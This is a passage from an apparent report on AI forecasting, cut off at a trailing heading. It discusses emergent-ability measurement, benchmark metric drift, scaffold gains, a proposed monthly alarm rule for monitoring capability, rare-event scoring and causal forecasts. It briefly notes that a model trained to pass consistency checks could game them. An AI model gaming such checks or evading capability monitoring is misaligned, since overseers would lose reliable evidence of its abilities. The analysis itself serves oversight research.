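The profits may also depend on skills other than accurate forecasting. Astral Codex Ten points out that an AI system can bet on hundreds of markets a week, whereas a person might need hours to find one with a bad price. The Preseen developer said he could not repeat his success, because his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and similar systems were now competing for the rest.

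FutureSearch's gain is small enough that luck could explain it. A trader with no skill who placed 100 independent bets of $1,000 at even odds would gain at least $6,000 about 31% of the time. In a convincing trial, researchers would choose the systems in advance, publish the results of every account (including those that lost money) and run the systems for much longer.

### How much better forecasts could become

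The best AI forecasters are now roughly as good as the best people, so the risk depends partly on how much better AI can get. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* compares them on a scale based on Metaculus scores, where an average person scores about 0, the best AI system 30, professional forecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. No forecaster can reach 100 if some events are truly random.

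Daniel Reeves, who coauthored a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks the limit may be close. In his study, markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues. Astral Codex Ten replies that sports leagues deliberately keep their contests uncertain, so sport is a poor guide to politics. It estimates that AI might reach 56 or 65 if its improvement on human forecasters were as large as some earlier advances. These estimates rest on loose analogies and some guessed figures. The article gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best people.

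Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted the opposite for geopolitical events, especially if the humans work in teams with simple tools. New results should help settle this fairly soon. If AI scores level off near those of the best people while the models keep improving at other tasks, that would support their prediction.

### Early warning, concentrated advantage and shared errors

Better foresight gives people more time to act. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as well as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. A similar improvement on today's best forecasts could give a health ministry months longer to prepare for an epidemic. Because AI forecasts are cheap, even a small agency could ask about hundreds of risks and repeat the questions every week.

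However, a warning is useful only if someone believes it. Astral Codex Ten doubts that AI forecasts will change policy much, because people already ignore good answers from AI. Its author did not accept AI estimates that a treaty he hopes for between the United States and China had a 1% or 2.2% chance. He may have been right, since AI forecasters have little track record on such unusual questions.

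Strong foresight can also give a few people an advantage over everyone else. Veniamin Veselovsky, a cofounder of Preseen, told Hürriyet Daily News that hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers and that AI systems will soon dominate prediction markets. He also worried that Russia or China might have better systems. He sells forecasts, so he has a reason to emphasize their power, but the concern is plausible. A warning about an epidemic can help everyone who hears it, but a seller who can predict the highest price a buyer will accept gains at the buyer's expense.

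Giving everyone access to the same system would reduce that advantage, but everyone could then make the same mistake at once. Suppose ten governments each have a 20% chance of missing a threat. The chance that all ten miss it is about 1 in 10 million if their errors are independent, but 20% if they all rely on one model with that same miss rate. A better model that missed only 10% of threats would still leave a 10% chance that every government was unprepared.

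Using different companies' models may not solve this. In the software experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, the three models' predictions of success or failure, made before work began, agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. That 13% is lower than any of the models' success rates, probably because an agreement counted as correct only if all three predictions were right. Even so, agreement did not indicate accuracy. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models also have more similar preferences, and attribute this to overlapping training text.

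People can restore some of the models' independence by changing how they question them. When Kaddour and colleagues told the models to look for bugs in the finished code, the models agreed on only 44% of tasks, and 38% of those agreements were correct. A government could also keep a few forecasters who work without AI. They would cost more and might be less accurate on average, but they would be less likely to miss the same threats as the models.

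## Telling a change in ability from a change in the measurement

A test score can rise without a matching improvement in what an AI system can do. The scoring may exaggerate a small improvement, the standard of comparison may change, or the questions may suit the system. A new scaffold can also produce a real gain even if the model is unchanged. An overseer who confuses these causes may raise a false alarm or miss a real change in capability.

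### How steady progress can look like a jump

Suppose a task has ten steps, an agent must get every step right, and success at one step has no effect on the others. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
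| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

If five successive models got each step of a ten-step task right 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, someone who saw only their chances of completing the whole task would notice almost no progress at first and then a leap. Log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of that chance, shows steadier progress, falling from 6.9 to 5.1, 3.6, 2.2 and 1.1.

A single pass-or-fail mark can have the same effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a benchmark compares an underlying score with a threshold and reports only whether the model cleared it. On a multiple-choice question, a model's probability for the correct option might rise from 34% to 36% while a rival option falls from 36% to 34%, which changes its answer from wrong to right. If this happens on many questions at about the same time, accuracy jumps even though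 the model has hardly changed.

Such a leap can still matter. If the ten steps make up a cyberattack, the rise from 11% to 60% matters to the victim and could easily change a judgment about risk. The smoother measure is useful because it gives earlier warning.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers have argued for years about whether language models really acquire abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper concludes that extrapolating the performance of smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities.

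Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the choice of metric. They showed that most apparent jumps disappear under smooth measures such as the Brier score or the probability of the correct answer, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026). The same paper describes a later project, DataDecide, in which smooth measures made results on five well-known benchmarks more than 80% predictable from training runs that used 0.01% of the computing power. If that holds widely, developers should be able to predict many abilities before they appear.

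In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found that smooth measures do not remove every jump. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and, during training, repeatedly tested them on 12 sets of questions. On eight sets, scores improved from the start as the pretraining loss (the model's average log loss on its training text) fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematics problems, all three models scored at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

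Du and colleagues checked the two exams with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for all four options. A model that gives 25% to every option scores 0.75. Before the tipping point, the models' Brier scores improved but were never better than 0.75. A model can improve that far without knowing any answers. If it puts 70% on a random option and 10% on each of the others, it scores 1.02 on average, and it can reach 0.75 just by spreading its probability evenly.

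This is good evidence that the metric does not explain everything. But Du and colleagues found a point where progress starts, after which scores rose gradually. The smooth measures also covered only the exams, which are multiple-choice. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) note that a model has to learn this format as well as the subject, and they attribute sudden gains on one of the exams, MMLU, to learning the format. The tipping point may therefore mark when the models learned to choose among lettered options, rather than when they learned subjects such as law or chemistry.

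Zhao and colleagues offer luck in training as another explanation. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs with the same data and model size can produce different models. The researchers trained small models from hundreds of random starting points to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that could add the longer numbers and those that could not. The groups remained when the researchers used a measure based on log loss instead of marking answers right or wrong.

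For example, if the share of training runs that succeed rises from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80% as models get larger, a developer who trains one model of each size might see a jump, with the two smaller models failing and the two larger ones succeeding. The jump is real for those four models, but a second developer who repeats the work might see it one size earlier or later.

Zhao and colleagues also reset the final layers of a small Qwen model 80 times and retrained it each time on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mix, most runs scored near zero. When they made up 10%, some runs still scored near zero and the others scored 25% or more. When they made up more than 20%, every run scored about 25% or more. Guessing earns 25% on this exam, so the runs near zero differed from the rest mainly in whether the model had learned to give a valid answer.

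These models are small, and resetting a few layers is only a substitute for training from scratch, which would cost too much to repeat 80 times on a leading model. Nobody yet knows how much the abilities of leading models depend on luck. Still, if one model lacks a dangerous ability, an overseer should not assume that another model of the same size trained on the same data will lack it too.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, noting that sharp changes also appear in smooth measures and in models' internal workings during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are. An overseer who sees a jump can at least run the checks that *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends, such as using a smooth score, separating easy questions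 from hard ones, varying the prompts and removing worked examples. If the jump still appears after all of these checks, it is less likely to come from the test.

Forecasting tests avoid part of this problem because the Brier score is already smooth. But parity with human forecasters is a threshold, so a system that improves slightly every month can cross it without any sudden change in ability.

### When the yardstick moves

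Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench's market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts from July 2024 had not changed. Dominus traced the fall to the last term in the index formula:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + average market error))

On the 57 market questions with known outcomes, the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173. That figure stayed the same, but the average market error covers the whole pool of questions, and it rose by about 37% as the pool became harder:

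| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' adjusted score | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Average market error | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Sum | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Square root of the sum | 0.197 | 0.244 |
| Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

The same drift hid progress by AI systems. The nearest AI entry had an index of 75.8 in April, according to Good Judgment, and Cassi's system had 76.6 in August, a difference of 0.8 points. The April index implies an adjusted score of about +0.0025, slightly worse than the market, while Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220, better than the market. With August's average market error, the April entry's index would have been about 71.8, so the like-for-like gain was nearly five points. Cassi's score is uncertain, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger.

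A cruder mistake is to read a change of units as a change in ability. Dominus found that the leaderboard's data file switched from Brier scores, where lower is better, to index values, where higher is better, after 4 March 2026 without changing the column names. Anyone who plotted the whole file would see scores jump from about 0.1 to about 70.

The best protection is a reference that cannot change. The superforecasters' 2024 forecasts can serve as one despite their age, because any change in the score of a fixed set of forecasts must come from the measurement. Testers can also publish the adjusted score next to the index, as Dominus recommends. When a company replaces some of its questions, as Artificial Analysis did in October 2026, it can rescore the older systems on the new set.

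### How many questions it takes to see a real gain

Even when the measurement stays the same, chance can hide a real improvement or create a false one. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models on ForecastBench were improving by about 0.016 Brier points a year. Suppose a new system really is better than an old one by that amount, and both answer the same questions. The difference between their Brier scores will vary widely from question to question, and we can assume it has a standard deviation of 0.15.

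Over n independent questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.15/√n. To count as significant at the usual 5% level, the measured average must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of getting that result, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, so the tester needs

n = (2.8 × 0.15 ÷ 0.016)² ≈ 690 questions

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

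| True gain in Brier points | Questions needed if the standard deviation is 0.065 | Questions needed if it is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 520 | 2,760 |
| 0.016 | 130 | 690 |
| 0.032 | 30 | 170 |

The lower standard deviation is based on Dominus's confidence interval for the superforecasters' lead over the market, which implies a value of about 0.065. The value is low because the superforecasters and the market usually gave similar probabilities. Two AI systems that search for news independently may disagree more. Whatever the standard deviation, detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many questions.

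Testing both systems on the same questions greatly reduces the number of questions needed. A calibrated forecaster who always says 80% has Brier scores with a standard deviation of 0.24. If two similar forecasters answered separate sets of questions, the tester would need about 3,500 questions in each set to detect the same gain. It is therefore worth running last year's model on this year's questions, although part of the gap may come from the new model's more recent information rather than better judgment.

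Related questions raise the number needed. ForecastBench may ask about one data series on up to eight dates, and an unexpected jump in a share price could spoil all eight forecasts at once. If questions come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between the score differences within a group, the tester must multiply the number of questions by

1 + (m − 1)r

With groups of eight and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 3.1, which raises the number of questions from 690 to about 2,140. If the correlation were 1, each group of eight would give only as much information as one question.

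The Forecasting Research Institute replies that ForecastBench covers so many subjects and time spans that it effectively contains many independent questions. This variety helps, but one war can affect oil prices, share prices and casualty counts at once. Testers can account for known connections by treating each group of related questions as a unit when they calculate the margin of error.

### Gains without a new model

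The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example of an ability that appeared without a larger model. Language models suddenly got much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

A scaffold can have a similar effect on the ten-step task. Suppose it lets the agent notice a failed step and retry it once. A step that used to work 80% of the time now fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 4% of the time. The chance of completing all ten steps rises from 11% to 66%. This assumes that the agent always notices its failures and can undo them, which is optimistic because agents judge their own work badly.

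Metaculus estimated that a good scaffold improved forecasting as much as about nine months of model progress (roughly 6 to 12). In its autumn 2025 tournament, the five best scaffolded bots beat a simple bot with the same model by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question, while models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. A typical scaffold probably adds less, since these five had the best results and may have been lucky. But in July 2026, Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the estimate was about nine months old, and several people in the field thought it was too low.

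A leaderboard position does not show where a gain came from. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) describes two entries that tied for second place on ForecastBench in January 2026. xAI gave an early version of Grok 4.20 its usual search and programming tools and averaged eight forecasts. Cassi combined OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 in a much more elaborate scaffold.

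One step in Cassi's scaffold compares its forecast with the market price and has a model reconsider any large disagreement. This step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01, equal to about seven months of progress at 0.016 a year. The extra accuracy came from information in the market price.

Showing models the market price can also hide their progress. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues found that the best scores on market questions were improving by 0.015 Brier points a year when models saw the price and by 0.036 when they did not. If a model copies the price, better judgment does little to improve its score. GPT-4.5 still led on market questions at that time, although several newer models were available.

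By contrast, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* found no progress in how much information models add to the price. Both results could be correct, because a model can get better at working out information the price already reflects without finding any that it doesn't. The scores for forecasts made without the price are a better guide to how well a model would do on questions that have no market, while the paper's measure is more relevant to trading.

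To separate the contributions of model and scaffold, a tester can try both models in both scaffolds. Here are some invented Brier scores:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.130 | 0.121 |
| New model | 0.118 | 0.104 |

The new model alone improves the score by 0.012 and the new scaffold alone by 0.009. Together they improve it by 0.026, more than the sum, because the new model makes better use of the new scaffold than the old one does. An overseer who tested the new model only in the old scaffold would see less than half of the gain. Outside developers can also build a better scaffold months after a model's release, so a single test at release is not enough.

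### How the projected dates fared

Several organizations have drawn trend lines to estimate when AI systems would match the best human forecasters:

| Projection | Central date for parity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, October 2025 | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 |
| ForecastBench, January 2026 | November 2026 | January 2026 to November 2027 |
| ForecastBench, March 2026, using Brier scores | March 2027 | February 2026 to January 2028 |
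| ForecastBench, March 2026, using the Brier Index | May 2027 | April 2026 to May 2028 |
| Metaculus, spring 2026, simple bots only | June 2027 | None |

The Forecasting Research Institute reported likely parity in July 2026, four months before the central date of its October projection. All four of its intervals include July, but this is weak evidence for them because each covers about two years. The March projections missed by eight and ten months, although the institute made them much closer to the event.

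The two March dates differ only because of the scale. Improving the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.24 adds 1.0 point to the index, while improving it from 0.09 to 0.08 adds 1.7, so progress that forms a straight line on one scale forms a curve on the other. The institute said it had no strong evidence for preferring either line. It also warned that it had fitted the lines to a small number of models, and that the intervals did not allow for progress speeding up or slowing down.

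A more basic problem is that the models behind the October trend line used simple prompts and had no access to news. Bastani and colleagues expected better prompts and current information to improve on their results, and Cassi's system, which reached parity, had both. Parity may therefore have come early because of better scaffolds as well as better models.

The October projections for each type of question were closer. Parity on data questions was projected for June 2026, and the institute dates it to May. Parity on market questions was projected for March 2026, and according to Dominus, an AI system first passed the superforecasters on those questions on 29 June. The projected date for the overall score was later than both of these projected dates, probably because different models led on the two types of question and a single system had to do well on both.

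Metaculus's date, which has not arrived yet, is for simple bots with one standard prompt. Those bots were about 16 peer-score points behind the professionals. If a good scaffold is equivalent to nine months of progress, the date for scaffolded bots would be about September 2026. That fits the summer tournament, in which a team of the best bots almost tied with the professionals. Astral Codex Ten made a similar calculation in July and got a date of around January 2027. Both calculations are rough, since they differ by four months despite being so similar.

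### Setting an alarm

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) argues that people who predict new abilities should score their predictions as weather forecasters do. They should state in advance when an ability will arrive and how sure they are, and count false alarms when it never does. The paper tests this on 466 small training runs that involve grokking, in which a model that has only memorized its examples suddenly begins to solve new ones. Alarms based on a single signal failed because some runs gave the same signal but never acquired the ability. Calibration fitted to one set of training conditions did not carry over to others. Leading models may behave differently, but their overseers also need to know how often an alarm would be false.

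A monitor of forecasting ability could use a rule like this:

1. Decide in advance how large a gain would justify a new look at the risks, and collect enough questions to detect it.
2. Each month, give the newest system and the last fully assessed system the same new questions, with the same scaffold and the same access to market prices.
3. If the newest system leads by more than 1.96 standard errors, repeat the comparison on another new set of questions.
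4. If it leads by that much again, raise the alarm and test directly for dangerous abilities.

The monitor compares the newest system with the last fully assessed one because several small gains in a row could each be too small to trigger the alarm. It should run the same comparison when someone builds a much better scaffold, using the new scaffold for the newest system and the old scaffold for the assessed one. Scoring the same set of old forecasts every month would show whether the measurement had changed.

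The second comparison greatly reduces false alarms. If nothing has changed, a single comparison will wrongly show a gain 2.5% of the time, so a monitor who relied on one comparison a month would have about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Requiring two gains in a row reduces this to less than 1%. It also lowers the chance of catching a real gain promptly. If each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting the gain, both will do so 64% of the time, although a lasting gain can still trigger the alarm in a later month.

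For tasks with many steps, the monitor should watch the success rate for each step. Suppose a 50% chance of completing a ten-step attack would be unacceptable. An agent reaches that chance when it gets each step right about 93% of the time. An alarm set at 85% per step would sound when the agent could complete the attack only about 20% of the time.

Live questions also take time to resolve. If each monthly set needs 50 days, the second result arrives about 80 days after testing begins, and by then the public may have been using the system for weeks. A monitor could respond to the first result with easy precautions, such as checking more closely how people are using the system, and hold off on more demanding measures until the second result confirms the alarm.

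## What the tests miss: rare, distant and conditional events, and AI progress itself

Overseers can compare two systems only on questions whose outcomes they will eventually see. Many questions about societal-scale risk don't meet this requirement. Thousands of forecasting questions may resolve without a severe pandemic occurring, the effects of a new technology may take decades to appear, and nobody can observe what would have happened under a law that never passed.

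### Why rare events hardly affect a score

Suppose the true chance of a disaster this year is 0.1% and a system says 1%. A ministry that relied on this figure might spend ten times too much on preparing. But the mistake adds only

(0.01 − 0.001)² ≈ 0.00008

to the system's expected Brier score. The gap that Bastani and colleagues once measured between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters was 0.020, about 250 times as large. A system could match the superforecasters on ForecastBench and still be wrong by a factor of ten about every rare event.

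Log loss gives such mistakes more weight, especially when the forecaster understates the risk:

| True chance | Stated chance | Added to expected Brier score | Added to expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.00008 | 0.007 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.020 |

A forecaster might say 1% when the true probability is 0.1%, or 0.1% when it is 1%. Under the Brier score, either error adds less than a hundredth as much to the expected penalty as saying 60% for a fair coin toss. Under log loss, the overstatement adds about a third as much as the coin-toss error, and the understatement about two thirds.

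However, log loss penalizes a forecaster for understating a risk only when the event happens. If the true chance is 1%, then each time the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who says 0.1% scores about 0.009 better than one who correctly says 1%. When it does happen, the first forecaster scores 2.3 worse. The event happens on average once in 100 questions, so the worse forecaster may lead for a long time.

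Not seeing a rare event also proves little about how rare it is. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on each of 300 independent questions, there is about a 5% chance that it never happens (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A tester who sees no events in 300 questions therefore can't rule out a chance near 1%. Ruling out anything above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 questions.

Tournaments also encourage forecasters to avoid very small probabilities. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's studies, reports that 38% of the winning bots in autumn 2025 set a minimum and maximum for their forecasts, and that these bots tended to score higher than the other winners. Such limits are sensible in a tournament, because a near-certain forecast on one misread question can wipe out a season's gains. But a bot that never goes below 1% gives the same forecast for a one-in-100 risk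 and a one-in-a-million risk.

Testers can sometimes break a rare event into more common steps. If a dangerous outbreak has a 10% chance of starting, a 10% chance of spreading abroad once it starts, and a 10% chance of overwhelming hospitals once it spreads, the chance of all three is 0.1%. There may be enough past outbreaks to check the first two steps, but the third is harder to check because few outbreaks spread abroad.

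### Extreme values that yes-or-no questions hide

Researchers can use simulated worlds to test forecasts of disasters without waiting for real ones. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilizations found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. Computer players control every civilization. The researchers pause each game at turn 60, give the model a written report on the world so far, and ask about later turns, up to turn 270. They then resume the game to find out what happens.

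Nine leading models of 2025 had an average Brier score of 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead and 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the models did at 210 turns. The models answered questions about the current turn almost perfectly, so misreading the reports was not the main problem. They also underestimated how often a civilization's finances collapse. At the longest horizons, about half of the treasuries ended up below the models' 10th-percentile forecasts, when only about a tenth should have.

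A yes-or-no question can miss this kind of error. Suppose two models forecast an epidemic that ends with 500 cases. Both give a 90% chance to 500 cases. The first gives the remaining 10% to 5,000 cases, and the second gives it to 5 million. Asked whether there will be more than 1,000 cases, both say 10% and get a Brier score of 0.01. The continuous ranked probability score, which covers every possible threshold, separates them:

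- First model: 0.1² × (5,000 − 500) = 45
- Second model: 0.1² × (5,000,000 − 500) ≈ 50,000

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that this difference can reverse a ranking. They compared models' forecasts with their general capability, as measured by an index that combines many benchmarks. A positive correlation means that more capable models forecast better, and a negative one that they forecast worse:

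| Subject | Near forecasts | Distant forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Freeciv | +0.67 (30 turns) | −0.42 (210 turns) |
| Measles in American states, 1928–1962 | +0.64 (2 weeks) | −0.41 (20 weeks) |

The confidence intervals for both negative figures almost reach zero, but a controlled experiment supports the figures. The researchers simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until a public health measure reversed them, and the more capable models again did worse (−0.62). When the series grew in a straight line before a similar fall, the more capable models did better (+0.61). They seem to recognize exponential growth more readily and to extend it too far. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might end the hyperinflation. It still extrapolated the trend, and its central estimates were about seven million times too high.

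The more capable models did better on the yes-or-no questions about Freeciv (+0.45). An overseer who looked only at Brier scores would see steady progress and miss the growing errors about extreme values.

The result may not carry over to a complete forecasting system, because in most of these experiments the models saw bare numbers, had no search tools and did little reasoning. When told that a series showed COVID-19 cases in a named country, the more capable models again did better (+0.39). But naming the country didn't help with hyperinflation, even though the models could identify the crisis when asked. The researchers also chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series knowing that they had stopped growing. They did not select the measles seasons this way, so those are better evidence of how often the problem would arise.

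### Forecasts that come due too late

ForecastBench includes some questions about the next ten years, but someone choosing an AI adviser today can't wait for the answers. The Freeciv results suggest that short-range scores may be a poor substitute, so researchers look for other evidence.

The record of human forecasters is one possible source of evidence about distant events. Astral Codex Ten calls a study of 25-year forecasts by Philip Tetlock and colleagues the "lone bright spot" in this area. The study covers features of world politics that change slowly, and a forecaster can score well on such questions without skill. If only 2% of borders move in 25 years, someone who always says "no change" gets a Brier score of 0.02. A fair test must compare the experts with that simple rule. Even if they beat it, the result would show that some distant events are predictable, not that an AI system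 can predict them.

Researchers could also train a model only on old text, such as text written before 1990, then ask it to forecast events in 2015 and score its answers immediately. A modern model would not be a good substitute, because its knowledge of later events affects its answers even when it is told to ignore them. But there is much less old text, so the model trained on it would probably be weaker than today's leading systems. The test would also have the usual problems of a backtest, such as leaked outcomes and questions chosen with hindsight.

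Comparing forecasters with one another can also reveal errors. If one says 1% and another says 30%, at least one of them is wrong by 14.5 percentage points or more, whatever the truth is. But forecasters who agree may still be wrong, which limits any scheme that rewards them for predicting what another good group will say. Such a reward arrives quickly, but two groups with the same mistaken view would both earn it, and AI systems trained on similar text might easily share such a view.

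Long-range forecasts need not be worse in every field. Astral Codex Ten's article on the limits of forecasting suggests that whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 might depend mainly on facts about technology and economics that a brilliant enough person could work out now. If so, errors on this question would mostly reflect ignorance, which better forecasters could reduce.

### What consistency checks can show

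A forecaster's answers to related questions have to fit together, and testers can check this today for events in 2050. The main study of this approach is by Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They used ten rules of probability, including these:

- The probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 1.
- If A guarantees B, then B must be at least as likely as A.
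- P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B).

A model that gives a treaty a 40% chance of being signed, and a 50% chance of being ratified if signed, should give a 20% chance of both. If it gives 30%, at least one of the three numbers is wrong, but this check doesn't show which.

The researchers measured each inconsistency by the profit that a clever bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. If a is the probability that an event will happen and b the probability that it won't, the guaranteed profit is

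−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The measure is zero when the probabilities a and b add up to 1. Probabilities of 50% and 60% give 0.010, while 89% and 1% give 0.057, although both totals are ten points away from 100%. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%, which makes it useful for rare events.

Paleka and colleagues applied the checks to forecasters built on eight models, using questions from 2024 whose outcomes they knew. They then calculated the correlation between each forecaster's inconsistency and its Brier score:

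| Check | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Will happen and won't happen add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU, a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

By this measure, the ten checks together predicted forecasting accuracy only slightly better than a general exam did. (A second measure of inconsistency did better, at 0.85 and 0.66.) The rule for conditional probabilities was a much better predictor. It might have ranked first partly by luck, since the researchers tried many checks on a few models, but a longer version of the same rule also did well on both sets of questions.

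Consistency is less useful as a target. A model that answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks. Adjusting one model's forecasts to satisfy a particular rule made them more consistent with that rule, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent with the others. Training a model to pass the checks might therefore make them useless as evidence.

The researchers also published 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028. Once the outcomes are known, researchers can test whether the more consistent models of 2024 were also more accurate about events several years away.

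### What goes with an event and what it would cause

Policymakers often want to know what will happen if they do something. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* shows how a forecaster can answer a different question. In its example, Claude Opus 5 estimated the probability that AI would cause more than $1 billion in damage. The estimate was about 62% if the United States passed a law pausing the training of leading models by the end of 2026, and 8% if it did not.

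Claude gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing. It reasoned that Congress would act so suddenly only after a serious shock, which would also make large damages likely. It did not think the pause itself would cause a disaster. The 62% is a conditional probability, the chance of damage in situations where a pause happens, but the policymaker needs to know how a pause would change the chance of damage, which is a causal question. Researchers write P(B | A) for the conditional case and P(B | do(A)) for the causal one, where "do" means that someone brings A about, whether or not the circumstances that usually lead to it are present.

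An invented set of 1,000 possible futures shows how far apart the two answers can be:

| | Futures without a pause | Disasters | Futures with a pause | Disasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a shock | 50 | 40 (80%) | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| No shock | 890 | 89 (10%) | 10 | 0 (0%) |
| All | 940 | 129 (14%) | 60 | 30 (50%) |

Disasters happen in 50% of futures with a pause and 14% of those without one, yet a pause reduces the risk whether or not there is a shock. If shocks are the only thing that affects both pauses and disasters, a pause in every future would reduce the overall chance of disaster from 17% to 6%.

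Asking about each row separately thus brings a forecaster closer to the causal answer. Ten yes-or-no circumstances would produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to work through but not for an AI system. According to Astral Codex Ten, at least one company tries something like this, but there are no studies of how well it works. The answer will still mislead if the list leaves out an important common cause. It will also mislead if the list includes things the pause would change, such as the number of powerful models in use, because holding those fixed would hide part of the pause's effect.

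FutureSearch takes a simpler approach and tells its forecaster to imagine advising someone who is about to make a decision. It recommends this only when one person will decide soon, supplies the background and can't easily reverse the choice. Grants often meet these conditions, but an act of Congress does not. The company says it has not solved its own example. It judges the method mainly by reading the forecaster's reasoning, which is weak evidence, especially from a company that sells the product.

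Even ordinary conditional questions are hard to test, because they can be scored only when the condition comes true. If each condition had a 1.5% chance of coming true, like the pause, a tester would need about 67 questions to expect to score one.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Astral Codex Ten reported this in November 2026 after talking to the institute's staff. The staff thought the systems had partly misunderstood what a conditional question was. They expected gradual improvement but believed AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at such questions. The institute does not seem to have published the test, so readers can't check how large the difference was or which models it covered. It planned to have a better measure within a few months.

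Conditional questions could also help with distant events. The Forecasting Research Institute has had experts draw up "conditional trees" to find informative questions about AI risk. Suppose someone gives a disaster by 2050 a 5% chance, but would raise this to 20% if a certain warning sign appeared by 2030. With a 20% chance of the sign appearing, the forecaster should lower the estimate to 1.25% if it doesn't, since 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1.25% = 5%. By 2030 a tester can score the forecast of the warning sign and check whether the forecaster revises as promised, but still won't know whether the sign predicts disaster.

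### Replaying history in a game

Lee and colleagues tested causal forecasts in the game Freeciv because a saved game, unlike real history, can be continued from the same point in several ways. They copied a game at the point of the forecast, changed one thing in the copy, and let the computer players continue. In one trial a civilization became a republic, and in another it received 500 gold. The researchers told each model about the change, asked it for a new forecast, and compared both its old and new forecasts with what happened in the altered game.

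For all nine models, the new forecasts were closer to the outcome on average. The improvement ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the change of government and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. The models therefore drew some useful conclusions about cause and effect.

A check on Claude Opus 4.5 was less encouraging. Its Brier score was 0.169 without a condition, 0.165 with a meaningless condition, and 0.360 with the change to a republic as the condition. The model was clearly responding to the change of government, not just to the word "if", but its forecasts became much less accurate. Both results could hold if the new government made the game much harder to predict, and ignoring the change would have made the forecasts even worse.

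These were pilot studies with only two changes. The computer players also follow fixed rules, whereas a real government or company might respond to a policy in a way nobody had considered. Lee and colleagues say skill at the game may not transfer to such opponents. No larger set of results on causal questions seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

The researchers also suggest continuing each game many times with different random events. If a civilization collapses in 10 of 10,000 continuations, testers know the chance is about 0.1% and can score a forecast against that figure. This would let them test judgments about rare events without waiting for one to happen.

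Questions about real policies avoid the artificial setting, but their correct answers can come only from good studies of those policies, which a model may have seen in training. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) names a policy, a country and a year, and asks models whether some outcome would have risen, fallen or stayed about the same without the policy. The three choices also don't measure the model's confidence or its estimate of the effect's size.

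### Forecasts of AI progress

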